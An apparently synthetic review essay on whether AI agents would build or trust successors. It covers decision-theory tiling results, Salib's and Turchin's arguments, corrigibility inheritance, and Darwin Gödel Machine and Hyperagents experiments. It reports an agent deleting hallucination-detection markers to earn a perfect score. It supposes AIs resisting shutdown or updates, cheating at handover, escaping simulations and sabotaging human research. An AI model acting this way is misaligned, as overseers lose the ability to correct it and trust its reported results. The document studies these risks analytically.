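The two-button game violates Policy Coordination because pressing green twice is the best policy, but the agent rates green below red each time. Demski and colleagues object that Theorem 2 assumes most of what it was meant to prove. The agent trusts itself because the theorem stipulates that it believes its own decisions are good, not because of how it makes them.

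Theorem 3 keeps UDT 1.0 and replaces Policy Coordination with assumptions that make the agent reason about its own decision rule. Suppose a road-builder chooses a material today and a route tomorrow, with these payoffs:

| | North route | South route |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | 8 | 5 |
| Brick | 6 | 3 |

The agent can also order stone and, in the same action, change its own program so that it must take the north route tomorrow. The proof that this change gains it nothing relies on an assumption at each step.

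1. Modifying itself is worth the same as ordering stone in the ordinary way, on the condition that tomorrow's choice is north. That is 8. This is *Fine-Grained Fairness*. It goes with *Limited Self-Modification*, by which each modification changes exactly one other choice and can't force a further modification.
2. No entry in the table is higher than the best pair, so the modification is worth at most what that pair is worth, also 8.
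3. Now describe tomorrow's choice only as "the route that belongs to the best pair", without naming it. The agent expects at least 8 from the best material under this description too. This is *Faith in Joint Argmax*.
4. The route that belongs to the best pair is also the one that looks best when the agent considers tomorrow's choice by itself. This is *Action Coordination*, which the two-button game would violate.
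5. The agent is certain that tomorrow it will do whatever its decision rule selects, though it may not know what that is. This is *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*. The description in step 4 therefore tells it nothing new, and ordering stone while leaving tomorrow open is worth at least 8.

The parent reaches this conclusion from the rule its later self will follow, without having to predict the route. Theorem 3 therefore comes much closer to the Vingean principle than the other two theorems do.

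The theorem's main limit for the question of successors is in step 1. It covers only a patch to a single choice that is certain to take effect, whereas a parent that hands over to a newly built agent changes every later choice at once. Demski and colleagues call this restriction severe and expect that it can be weakened considerably. They don't expect it to disappear for agents that learn, because some consequences of a permanent change are always still to come, so a learning agent can't find out whether the change was good. They present all three results as sketches.

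### Where the prior comes from

UDT depends heavily on the prior, because the agent keeps acting on it however much it learns. Causal and evidential decision theorists need only their current beliefs. Demski defends UDT in *Coherent Care* but counts this dependence on the prior as a real drawback.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives the example of imaginary lizards that reward agents for refusing counterfactual muggings on Earth. Suppose the agent's prior gives a one-in-a-million chance to a world where such lizards pay $100 million. Refusing is then worth about $100 in expectation, compared with $45 for paying, so the agent refuses Omega. It would still refuse after a lifetime of evidence that there are no lizards, because it decides as it would have wanted to before seeing any of that evidence. Agents need broad priors to learn, but a broad prior contains many such worlds, so a UDT agent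 that starts with one will probably fail to learn.

This is worse for a logical inductor. Its earliest probabilities can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to compute better ones, and a UDT agent built on it would have to keep the commitments it would have made using those probabilities.

Demski and colleagues want an agent that sets evidence aside only when there is a reason to, and they vary the counterfactual mugging to show when that is. The coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega tosses it a few times in front of the agent before the toss that counts. In one version, Omega considers what the agent would have done after seeing those same tosses. Paying is then worthwhile if the probability of heads, $h$, satisfies

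$$-10h + 100(1-h) > 0,$$

which means that $h$ is below 10/11. Ten heads in ten demonstration tosses would put $h$ at 11/12, and a UDT agent that had seen them would refuse to pay. In the other version, Omega averages over everything the agent might have seen. The UDT agent then treats the coin as fair and pays whatever the demonstration showed. Its behaviour follows the evidence in exactly the cases where Omega's does.

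Demski and colleagues would like thinking to count as evidence in the same way, but it isn't clear what an agent observes when it only thinks for longer. One option is to treat the agent's complete list of probabilities as the observation. But at any finite time, a sentence that states the whole list is far longer than any sentence on the list, so the agent has no probability for it. Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules that would give such long sentences probabilities. Demski and colleagues conjecture that with a few more conditions of this kind, a version of UDT 1.0 would tile, but they haven't proved it.

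### How good an unknown choice will be

Demski and colleagues like Faith in Joint Argmax the least of the assumptions in Theorem 3. Applied to chess, it requires a player's estimate of how good their next move will be to be as high as it would be if they already knew the move. This is stronger than being confident of finding a good move. The assumption comes close to breaking the Vingean principle, even though it doesn't require the agent to predict its choice.

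A road-builder short of computing time could easily fail to meet this standard. It might value stone with the north route at 8 but expect only 7 from stone with "whichever route belongs to the best pair", because it isn't sure its comparison will be correct. It would then gain 1 by committing to the north route today.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a manuscript on a personal website, tries to make this gap one that an agent can eliminate by learning. It shows that an agent that underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε can prefer a self-modification by at most ε. The other steps of the proof are exact equalities, so they don't increase the error. In the example, the agent's preference for fixing the route is at most 1.

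The agent in the manuscript then faces the same pair of choices repeatedly. It uses a learning method by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer in which each hypothesis names an option and predicts its reward, and loses influence if the reward doesn't arrive. The agent's average shortfall per round tends to zero. If it fell short by 1 in each of 100 rounds out of its first 10,000, the average so far would be 0.01. The manuscript argues that mistakes at the Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure steps shrink in the same way.

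An average that tends to zero still allows infinitely many mistakes, as long as they become rare. That may be good enough for choosing a route, but it is much less reassuring for a handover, because a parent that gives control to a bad successor even once may get no further rounds.

The argument also holds only if the agent's choices are independent, meaning that what it does today is no evidence about what it will do tomorrow. The manuscript gives a numerical counterexample, which fits the road-builder with different payoffs. Suppose stone is worth 0.9 with the north route and 0.2 with the south, while brick is worth 0.8 with the north and 0.1 with the south. Stone is better on either route. But if ordering stone is a sure sign that the agent will go south, and ordering brick that it will go north, the agent expects 0.2 from stone and 0.8 from brick, so it orders brick.

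The manuscript offers two ways to avoid assuming independence. The first is to guarantee tiling only in situations where the agent's actual choice is at least as good as the alternatives, whatever it does on the other occasion. These situations may not include the best one overall. The second is for the agent to commit itself to trying every combination infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of the rounds. It can do this without any irreversible edit, because it can learn what a version of itself that goes north would earn by going north. Exploration made the earlier attempt at a proof fail, but here it replaces the independence assumption. It doesn't help an agent that chooses only once.

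All of this applies to an agent that edits itself and keeps the same system of beliefs. If the parent builds a successor that learns separately, the successor will have its own probabilities, and the manuscript leaves open how the parent should value choices the successor makes using them. This seems to be one way in which replacement is harder than gradual self-editing, regardless of the size of the change.

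The manuscript suggests that the parent might send the successor information about how it evaluates choices. Demski had been working on communication between UDT agents, after Garrabrant proposed it as a way to improve the theorems. In working notes from October 2025, Demski recalls that he started from an informal proof sketch that turned out to be wrong, and discarded several drafts of a formal version (abramdemski, 2025).

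## An agent that declines to build its successor

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent has nothing to gain by changing itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have a lot to lose by doing so. In his view, the standard argument for why people should worry about a very capable AI also applies to an AI that builds something stronger than itself, because it runs the same risk its own makers ran.

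The standard argument begins with the *orthogonality thesis*, that an agent of any ability could have any goal. It adds *instrumental convergence*, the claim that survival and resources help with almost every goal, so a capable agent with the wrong goal will compete for both. The last premise is that it is hard to give an AI the goal one intends. The first two premises apply whoever the builder is, and Salib needs only weak versions of them, that a successor could have a different goal and would then interfere with the parent. So the argument depends mostly on whether an AI would find it as hard as people do to pass on a goal. The economist Joshua Gans had earlier reached a similar conclusion by assuming that an AI couldn't do it, while Salib tries to show why it would be difficult.

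### Copying the goal that training left behind

An AI can train a successor with a copy of its own *objective function*, the code that its designers used to score its behaviour in training, but the two may still have conflicting goals. Salib gives the example of a paper-clip maker, AI1, that trains a better one, AI2, in this way. If the code gives AI1 credit only for clips that AI1 makes, the copy gives AI2 credit only for clips that AI2 makes, and the two compete for metal. Salib expects goals that refer to their owner to be common, because an AI would learn very little from a reward for every clip that anyone in the world makes. For the same reason, he doubts that an AI could safely make millions of exact copies of itself.

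AI1 could avoid this by having both programs serve a single objective function, stored in one place. But AI1 may not be pursuing that function. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns to pursue something that merely accompanied reward during training. Salib describes an experiment in which a program earned reward for opening chests. Each chest took a key, and there were always more chests than keys in training, so the program learned to collect every key. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half.

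In the same way, training may have rewarded AI1 for bending metal into clips until it valued the bending itself. AI2 might discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. AI2 would then score higher on the objective function, but AI1 would see it as wasting metal. AI1 can't simply copy its goal of bending metal into AI2, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers in its network. AI1 would first have to find the goal, and Salib wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to do this.

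The key-collecting program shows that a learned goal can differ from the one in the code. Salib's claim that this is the normal outcome relies more on argument than on examples. Many goals earn the same reward in training, and concrete goals such as finding food are easier to plan around than abstract ones such as having many descendants. Designers also discard systems that cheat to get a high score, including some that pursue the score directly.

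These arguments make some mismatch likely, but they don't show how harmful it would be. In the road example, the parent needed to be about 53% confident that its successor had the right goal when a wrong successor would merely be unhelpful, and about 96% confident when it would do great damage. Salib's case for refusing is strong only in the second situation. He allows that an AI might gladly be replaced by a successor that perfectly shared its highest priorities.

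### Whether an edited agent is still the same agent

Salib argues that AI1 faces a similar risk if it improves its own code, even though the result is arguably still AI1. The improved version, AI2, may not share AI1's goal, and AI1 cares about whether that goal survives, regardless of whether AI2 counts as the same AI. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, he added under the name petersalib that a new version with a different goal would not want to change back. It would protect its new goal, just as Omohundro's book-lover would after learning to enjoy burning books.

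The reply works for a goal such as "a road exists", but less well for goals that refer to the agent itself, which Salib expects to be common. If AI1's goal is to maximise the metal that AI1 bends, a separate machine is a competitor even if it is an exact copy, whereas an edited AI1 may still count as AI1. The agent therefore has a reason to refuse to build a successor that may not apply to an edit. But this depends on what the agent counts as itself, and an edit could change that too.

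Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, studies this problem with operators, which are rules that turn one list of numbers into another. The list describes the state of the system. An operator $U$ updates it, and an operator $D$ labels its parts, and so records which differences matter. Perrier asks whether the order of the two makes a difference:

$$[U, D] = UD - DU$$

If the result is zero, the update preserves the labelled distinctions. A criterion of identity is a third kind of operator, a *projector* $\Pi$, which keeps one component of the state and drops the rest. By that criterion, the system stays the same under the update if $[U, \Pi] = 0$.

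Suppose a system has two components, a goal and a method, each with a number. If the goal is the criterion, an update that triples the method's number and leaves the goal's unchanged passes the test, but an update that swaps the two numbers fails. The swap preserves their sum, so an observer who judges by the sum sees the same system, while one who judges by the goal sees a different system. No criterion that picks out part of this system is compatible with both the swap and the labels.

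Perrier concludes that a system able to edit its own test of sameness stays the same only relative to some test that is held fixed. For ordinary software, people keep such a test outside the program, for instance in its version history. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* makes the related practical point that a revised system that selects future successors may relax the standard for accepting them, so people have to recheck whatever guarantees they had established for the earlier system.

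Perrier's algebra weakens the objection to Salib, because an edited agent can truthfully count as the same agent by a test that ignores its goal. But the algebra doesn't show that a capable agent must rewrite its test for what counts as the same agent, and an agent could leave that test alone.

The two routes do differ for an agent that cares about its own continuation. *Eigenism* (2026) treats identity as a matter of degree, so an AI partly survives in others that are sufficiently connected to it. The paper argues that such an AI would welcome greater abilities but strongly resist an update that erased its distinct memories or changed its core pattern. To survive its own development, it would need updates that are "genuine merges, not replacements". Such an agent might turn down a successor that shared its other goals perfectly, because too little of the agent would survive the handover.

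### Giving a flawed goal to a better optimiser

Even if AI1 copies its goal exactly, it may have written the goal down wrongly and never noticed, because its own searches were too weak to expose the mistake. Suppose one plan in a million exploits a flaw in the wording and scores higher than any plan AI1 would want. If AI1 looks at a hundred plans chosen at random, it has about one chance in 10,000 of finding such a plan. A successor that looks at ten million will almost certainly find one, and will choose it because it has the top score.

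This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*: a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize hard for it. So a goal's good record under the parent is weak evidence about how it will work under the successor. The same applies when an agent edits itself, since an agent that installs a faster search routine will also consider more plans.

The successor may not be able to repair the mistake. It may see that its instructions are inconsistent, but it will meet situations that the parent couldn't have understood and may have no settled view about.

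A parent that suspects its goal contains errors could build a successor that searches less hard for the best action. In *quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, the agent starts from a trusted range of actions, keeps the fraction $f$ that score best by the written goal, and picks one of those at random. If the average error over the trusted range is at most $c$, the agent overrates its choice by at most $c/f$ on average. With $c$ at 0.001 and $f$ at 1%, the limit is 0.1. If the agent keeps only the best 0.01%, the limit rises to 10. A larger $f$ therefore makes the successor safer but less capable.

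### Parent and child

The handover can fail even if both agents have the right goal. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (2018), Alexey Turchin, a researcher at the Science for Life Extension Foundation, describes two ways an AI can modify itself. It can change its code while running, and risk crashing. Or it can change a copy and start that copy on another computer, but then there are two AIs of similar power and one of them has to be switched off.

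Turchin calls the second situation the "parent and child" problem. The parent must be able to shut the child down before the child can resist, or build it so that it won't want to resist. If the child passes its tests, the parent must be ready to switch itself off. The child may resist being shut down, and Turchin adds that it may be right to, since it might know that it is the better of the two. The parent may also refuse to step aside when it should.

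The parent has to test the child's ability, check it for bugs and verify its goal. A large gain in ability shows up quickly, but it also makes the child harder to control. Small gains take a lot of testing to detect. According to a chess programmer Turchin consulted, someone who expects a new chess program to be 1% better needs more than 10,000 games to confirm it. The result might be 5,050 wins to 4,950. Even that would be weak evidence, because if the two programs were equally good and no games were drawn, the new one would still win at least 5,050 games about one time in six.

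Dangerous behaviour can be rarer than a lost game. If the child would turn on its parent in one situation out of 10,000, then 10,000 randomly chosen tests have a 37% chance of missing it. The child might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Turchin suggests placing the child in a simulation inside another simulation, so that even after breaking out it couldn't be sure it had reached the real world. He notes that this would take a lot of computing power.

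The parent does have some advantages as a tester. *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a 2017 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that trusting a successor is much like cooperating with another AI, because an AI cannot fully understand an agent as complex as itself in either case. Turchin pointed out in the comments that a parent knows what it has built, whereas a stranger can show it fake source code. Another commenter agreed that a parent can create the successor inside a virtual machine and examine all its workings there.

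Later in the discussion, a commenter argued that even a radical redesign could be fairly safe if the parent has far more resources than the successor. The parent controls everything the successor sees, and could start it without any memory of a world outside the simulation. Only an extreme advantage in intelligence would let the successor overcome this. The drawback, according to the commenter, is that most values refer to the real world, so a successor that has never heard of roads can't show that it wants to build one. Some values, though not road-building, may be basic enough to express in pure mathematics.

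The parent also loses its advantage over the successor at the handover. If it transfers its resources gradually, it can watch the successor in real conditions while the parent is still stronger. But it most needs to know how the successor will behave when nobody can stop it, and no earlier stage reproduces that situation.

### Passing on the off switch

People who build an AI have to worry about both the AI and the agents it will build. An AI is *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. *Human Control* (2023) quotes a requirement from *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, that a corrigible agent may create new agents only if they are corrigible too. Without this rule, an AI could let people switch it off while a machine it had built carried on with the work.

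The requirement doesn't follow from an agent's willingness to be shut down. One way to produce that willingness is *utility indifference*, which adjusts the agent's payoffs so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a shutdown. *Human Control* notes that such an agent still has no incentive to avoid building agents that resist correction.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes a car-making agent that can build a second assembly line for petrol cars and put a sub-agent in charge. It can choose a sub-agent that stops when the main agent sends a signal or one that never stops, and both cost the same. An ordinary agent that isn't corrigible avoids the unstoppable sub-agent, because it plans for what will happen after someone presses the button that changes its goal. A correction that makes the agent indifferent to the button also makes it indifferent to which sub-agent it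 builds. A further correction makes it avoid the unstoppable one again. An agent that takes account of what happens after the press can also gain a weak incentive to lobby, which means trying to influence whether anyone presses the button.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a general method for changing a goal so that each agent passes corrigibility on to the agents it creates. The agent can refuse updates to itself and to every agent descended from it. It therefore loses nothing by building correctable agents, because it could always refuse the corrections, but the changed goal leads it to accept them. The goal also penalizes creating any agent that would not pass corrigibility on. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the agent performs as well as before when nobody requests an update.

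The proof assumes that the set of actions that create such chain-breaking agents is known. A designer might be able to list them for a simple assembly line, but when a parent designs a more intelligent successor, most of the problem is working out which designs belong in that set.

The problem of inheritance is easier to see when an agent builds a replacement than when it edits itself. An edited agent usually runs on the same machine, with the same physical switch, although an edit may remove the code that responds to the switch. A new machine needs its own switch, and people have to know the machine exists.

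### Reasons to build it anyway

An AI could have good reason not to build a successor and fail to see it. Salib therefore considers the order in which an AI would gain three abilities. He expects it to be able to recognise the danger first, then to improve AI, and last to pass its own goal on to a stronger AI. An AI that can deliberately improve itself must already know that agents have goals and that a stronger agent could pursue them in unexpected ways, which is nearly enough to recognise the danger. Passing on the goal comes last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with the right goal. He adds that most people can follow the plot of a film about dangerous AI, that few can advance the technology, and that nobody had worked out how to give an AI the right goal.

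Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". They would wait until they knew how to pass on their goals, which would give people time to solve the same problem first. If the problem were easier than Salib thinks, an AI could improve itself without a pause, but people would then probably solve the problem soon too.

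That last step assumes the problem is about equally hard for both. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. An AI might become smart enough to understand its own network, or work out how to build a successor that is much easier to understand. It could also run experiments on copies of itself, which people can't do with their own minds. And it only has to preserve its own goal. If that goal is to make paperclips, the AI can solve its problem by learning to build successors that are perfectly loyal to it, but this doesn't make anyone else safer.

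This could make Salib's reassurance a reason for concern. If simple goals are easier to pass on, an AI with complicated, humane goals would hold back from building a successor for longer than one that only wants paperclips. Methods for controlling a stronger AI might also make a hesitant AI more willing to build a successor, because it could use them on that successor.

An AI may also improve without taking steps it considers dangerous. Turchin distinguishes *evolution*, in which an AI learns, adds hardware and upgrades modules, from *revolution*, in which it replaces its architecture, goal system or main algorithm. He thinks revolutions bring most of the gains, but that an AI would usually prefer evolution because it is safer. He counts about 30 separate ways to improve. If each only doubled the AI's power and the gains multiplied, its power would increase by a factor of $2^{30}$, or more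 than a billion. Turchin doesn't claim that such estimates are precise, and nobody knows whether the gains would multiply in this way. But a few of them would be enough to take an AI past Salib's plateau.

Salib accepts that faster hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement. But he argues that an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people could notice, and that speed alone might change what an agent wants. A human mind running thousands of times faster would find the physical world almost frozen and might lose interest in it. That is possible, though a modest speed-up seems unlikely to change an agent's goals. The more serious worry is that small changes in those goals can add up over many small improvements.

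Competition can also make waiting the more dangerous choice. Turchin expresses the decision of an AI that wants to take power and judges risks by their average result. It refuses to improve itself if

$$p_1 > p_2 \times p_3,$$

where $p_1$ is its chance of success as it is, $p_2$ its chance after extensive improvement, and $p_3$ the chance that the improvement doesn't destroy it. A rival lowers $p_1$. Turchin therefore expects radical changes mainly from AIs that would otherwise face termination, and expects many of those AIs to fail.

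His inequality doesn't separately count the case that worries Salib, in which the successor survives with a different goal, but the road example does. Suppose again that a successor with the wrong goal would do damage worth −10, so the parent must be 96% confident that the successor has the right goal before handing over. If a rival would do the same damage and has a 50% chance of taking over unless the parent builds its successor first, the parent needs only about 48% confidence. If the rival's chance is 20%, the parent needs about 77%.

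Salib thinks that AIs could resist such pressure together. There may be only a few of them at first, some may be exact copies that can predict one another, and others could show each other their code to prove what they intend. They might even sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs, partly because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. But Salib's case for caution relies on learned goals being unreadable, and he admits that the same difficulty could make it hard to learn anything from another AI's code. An AI that fears becoming obsolete also has a reason to build its own successor before people do.

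If AIs can cooperate that well, they may not choose to stop. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant suggested that two rivals could agree on a design for a joint successor, build it somewhere both could monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it and then shut down. The successor would pursue a weighted mixture of their goals. Turchin objected that one of them might cheat when it was time to shut down.

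Salib limits his argument to AIs that have some model of their own goals. People might also use AIs without such a model to improve AI, which he calls a serious danger. Such a system has no reason to refuse, because it doesn't see the new AI as a threat to its goals.

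## Coding agents that write their own successors

Salib's prediction depends on AIs having a choice about whether to build a successor, which the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine do not have. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that repeatedly instructs a coding agent to improve its own code, tests the new version on programming tasks, and keeps it as a possible parent of later versions. Zhang and colleagues gave up the Gödel machine's proofs because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system will help. For example, a new testing tool might help an agent built on one language model but hinder an agent built on another.

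### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Each agent consists of a language model and ordinary program code around it. The code gives the model its task and tools such as a file editor, and controls how its answers are used. The agents can rewrite this code but cannot change the model. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent could in principle retrain its model too, but they left this for later work because it takes so much computing power.

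The first agent was deliberately simple. It could run commands, and it could view or overwrite whole files. One round goes as follows.

1. An outer program picks a parent from the archive, which at first contains only the first agent.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
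3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the successor.
4. The successor attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more, and the best agents attempt up to 200.
5. If the successor runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the outer program discards it.

A successor doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. Its score affects only how often the outer program picks it as a parent. If an agent solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and already has $n$ working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

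$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}.$$

The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents with few children, but no agent's weight reaches zero. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves 40% and has no children gets about 0.27, so the outer program picks it almost three times as often.

In this arrangement, the parent designs and builds its successor but doesn't approve it or hand anything over to it. The outer program tests the successor and decides which agent builds next. The parent stays in the archive, and the program may pick it again. Researchers set the goal by choosing the benchmark, and no agent can edit the tasks, the selection rule or the archive.

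The Löbian obstacle never comes up, because no agent has to trust another. The goal stays fixed because it is stored outside everything the agents can change. Omohundro's argument doesn't explain this, since no agent compares its successor's goal with its own. Every version is also tested on the same benchmark, so small losses in anything the benchmark measures can't accumulate unnoticed.

### What eighty rounds achieved

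Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (real problems from Python software projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). They also ran versions with one part removed or changed.

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system, best agent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
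| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best agent on SWE-bench had gained an editor that could show selected lines and replace a specific piece of text. It also made several attempts at each task and used a language model to choose among them. If an attempt changed nothing or only the test files, the agent started again. The best open-source agent designed by people scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks.

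When the first agent made all the edits, progress slowed early. This suggests that some of the full system's advantage came from agents that had become better at building successors. The evidence is fairly limited because a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The runs in the last two rows cost about $10,000 each. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $5 on Polyglot, compared with $350 on SWE-bench. Three full Polyglot runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

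The variant in the last row of the table is the closest to gradual self-editing, because it keeps only one current program and each edit starts from the previous one. It made almost no progress because some edits left the agent working but worse, and the next edit had to start from there. Edits that disabled the agent completely don't explain the result, because the system then went back to the last version that could still edit code. In the full system, the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two whose scores fell below their parents', at rounds 4 and 56. The archive let the system explore those lines without giving up its better agents.

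An archive is also useful because building a successor often fails outright. Only 51.3% of the new agents in the full SWE-bench run could still edit code. A program that changed itself in place, with no copy to return to, would probably have broken itself within a few rounds. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes some coding agents that do work in place. Gödel Agent alters its own functions in memory, and Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while it works on a software problem.

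The best agents' scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the system selected those agents for their success on the same tasks. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the run, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the whole benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the final agents with different language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the run, the first agent's code scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best agent's code scored 59.5%. On Polyglot, the scores with the same model were 35.6% and 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot gain is too small to be strong evidence. The Polyglot run had used o3-mini to solve the tasks, and many of the edits made in that run may compensate for weaknesses in o3-mini that Claude doesn't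 have.

The SWE-bench scores are also affected by flaws in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used the Verified subset because people had screened its tasks to make sure they were solvable. But in February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The research institute Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

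Memorized solutions can't be the whole reason for the rise from 20% to 50%, because the first and best agents used the same model, which had memorized the same solutions. Better tools may still have helped the model use them. The faulty tests matter more for selection, since an agent could lose its chance to become a parent when a test rejected its correct solution. They may also have influenced the edits, because o1 was given the benchmark's hidden tests when it proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues inspected the records and the edits by hand and found no agent with answers to particular tests written into its code.

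### A perfect score without the improvement

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model's input included a very long record of earlier work, its output sometimes described using a tool that it had not used. In one case, the output listed results for a set of tests and reported that they had all passed, although the model had not run any.

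To detect invented tool use, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers into the record whenever a tool really ran. A model that made up a tool's output would tend to copy the markers it had seen earlier in the record, so a checking program searched the model's own text for them. An agent earned up to 1 point for a task if the checker found no invented tool use, and up to 2 if the model had also used tools every time it was called. The final score was the average over three tasks.

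After 150 rounds, two agents stood out. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and tried fixes such as removing text about tools that had never run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 and was only two edits away from the initial agent. One edit removed the code that inserted the markers, although the instructions said to leave them alone. The model could still invent test results, but the checker could no longer detect them.

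The score could not have revealed this, because it was perfect. Zhang and colleagues say only that they observed it, and they reprint the edit, in which the deletion is easy to see. The archive also helped, because it records which edit produced which agent. On its own, the system would have ranked agent 114 above agent 96 and been more likely to build on agent 114.

The checker was outside the agents' control, and its code was hidden from them by Zhang and colleagues, who report that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was not hidden. But the checker read a record that the agents' own code produced. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff saw the same weakness in hard-wired goals, where the weak point was the routine that reads numbers; here it was the code that writes markers.

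This can also happen when the agent has no hostile goal. Agent 114's parent may have been trying to tidy the records, since its edit replaced the markers with a more structured format. The system selects for high scores, so it keeps an accidental change that raises the score just as it would keep a deliberate trick.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent's score measures how well it solves tasks, not how well it builds successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, introduced by Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues in 2025, is meant to measure the second skill. It rates an agent by its *clade*, a term the biologist Julian Huxley used for an ancestor and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains in its review of such systems that the measure combines the performance of the agents throughout a clade.

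Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks and has three children that solve 35%, 38% and 40%. Agent B solves 40%, but its three children solve 48%, 52% and 55%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would pick A as a parent almost twice as often as B. A measure based on descendants ranks B higher because its children average about 52%, compared with 38% for A's.

The main theoretical result is that a system with access to the true value of this measure for every agent could, under certain assumptions, simulate the original Gödel machine. This makes sense because a Gödel machine also takes later rewrites into account. A real system has to estimate the value from the few descendants it has built and tested, since most of an agent's possible descendants don't exist. For a new agent with no children, it can use only the agent's own score.

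Judging agents by their descendants makes the choice of parent less short-sighted, but it doesn't make the benchmark a better test. It could even spread the error from a bad score to an agent's ancestors. If agent 114 had been part of such a system, its false 2.0 would also have raised the value of its parent and grandparent.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks will also get better at editing its own code. This holds mainly for programming, because editing code is itself a coding task, while writing poetry, for example, is not. In the second step of each round, o1 looks for improvements by following instructions that people wrote and no agent can change.

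*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that fixed step. Jenny Zhang, who led the project, was also joint first author of the earlier paper. A *hyperagent* is a single program with two parts. The *task agent* solves the tasks, and the *meta agent* edits the program, including the meta agent itself. The meta agent's initial instruction is little more than to modify any part of the code. It can read the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds remaining.

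The researchers also tried this on two kinds of task besides programming. In one, an agent predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. In the other, it wrote a reward function, a rule for scoring behaviour, used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the run, the reward function had to make the robot walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median over five runs of 100 rounds each, on tasks kept back for the final test.

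| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, made for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, first agent makes all the edits | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, keeps only the latest version | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system did much better than the versions without an archive or without editable meta agents, but its difference from the hand-adapted system isn't statistically significant. Hyperagents seem to have matched what people could do by rewriting the instructions for each new kind of task, which is still useful because nobody had to do that rewriting.

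The first agent scored zero in paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the later gain came from learning how to submit an answer. On Polyglot, where the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption holds, the two systems improved by similar amounts. Hyperagents went from 8.4% to 26.7% on the whole benchmark, and the Darwin Gödel Machine had gone from 14.2% to 30.7%.

A further experiment tested whether the agents had become better at building successors in general. The researchers took hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They chose the hyperagents whose descendants had improved on them the most, giving less weight to gains that took many generations. This criterion is close to the idea behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine. For 50 rounds, each meta agent could edit the task agent, but the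 meta agent itself stayed fixed.

| Carried over from the earlier runs | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. This is good evidence that a series of agents can get better at making improvements, separately from the tasks they practised on. The advantage shrank in longer runs where the meta agent could also change. Systems that began with the experienced hyperagents improved faster at first, but after 200 rounds they reached 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that began from scratch, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't yet show improvement that speeds itself up.

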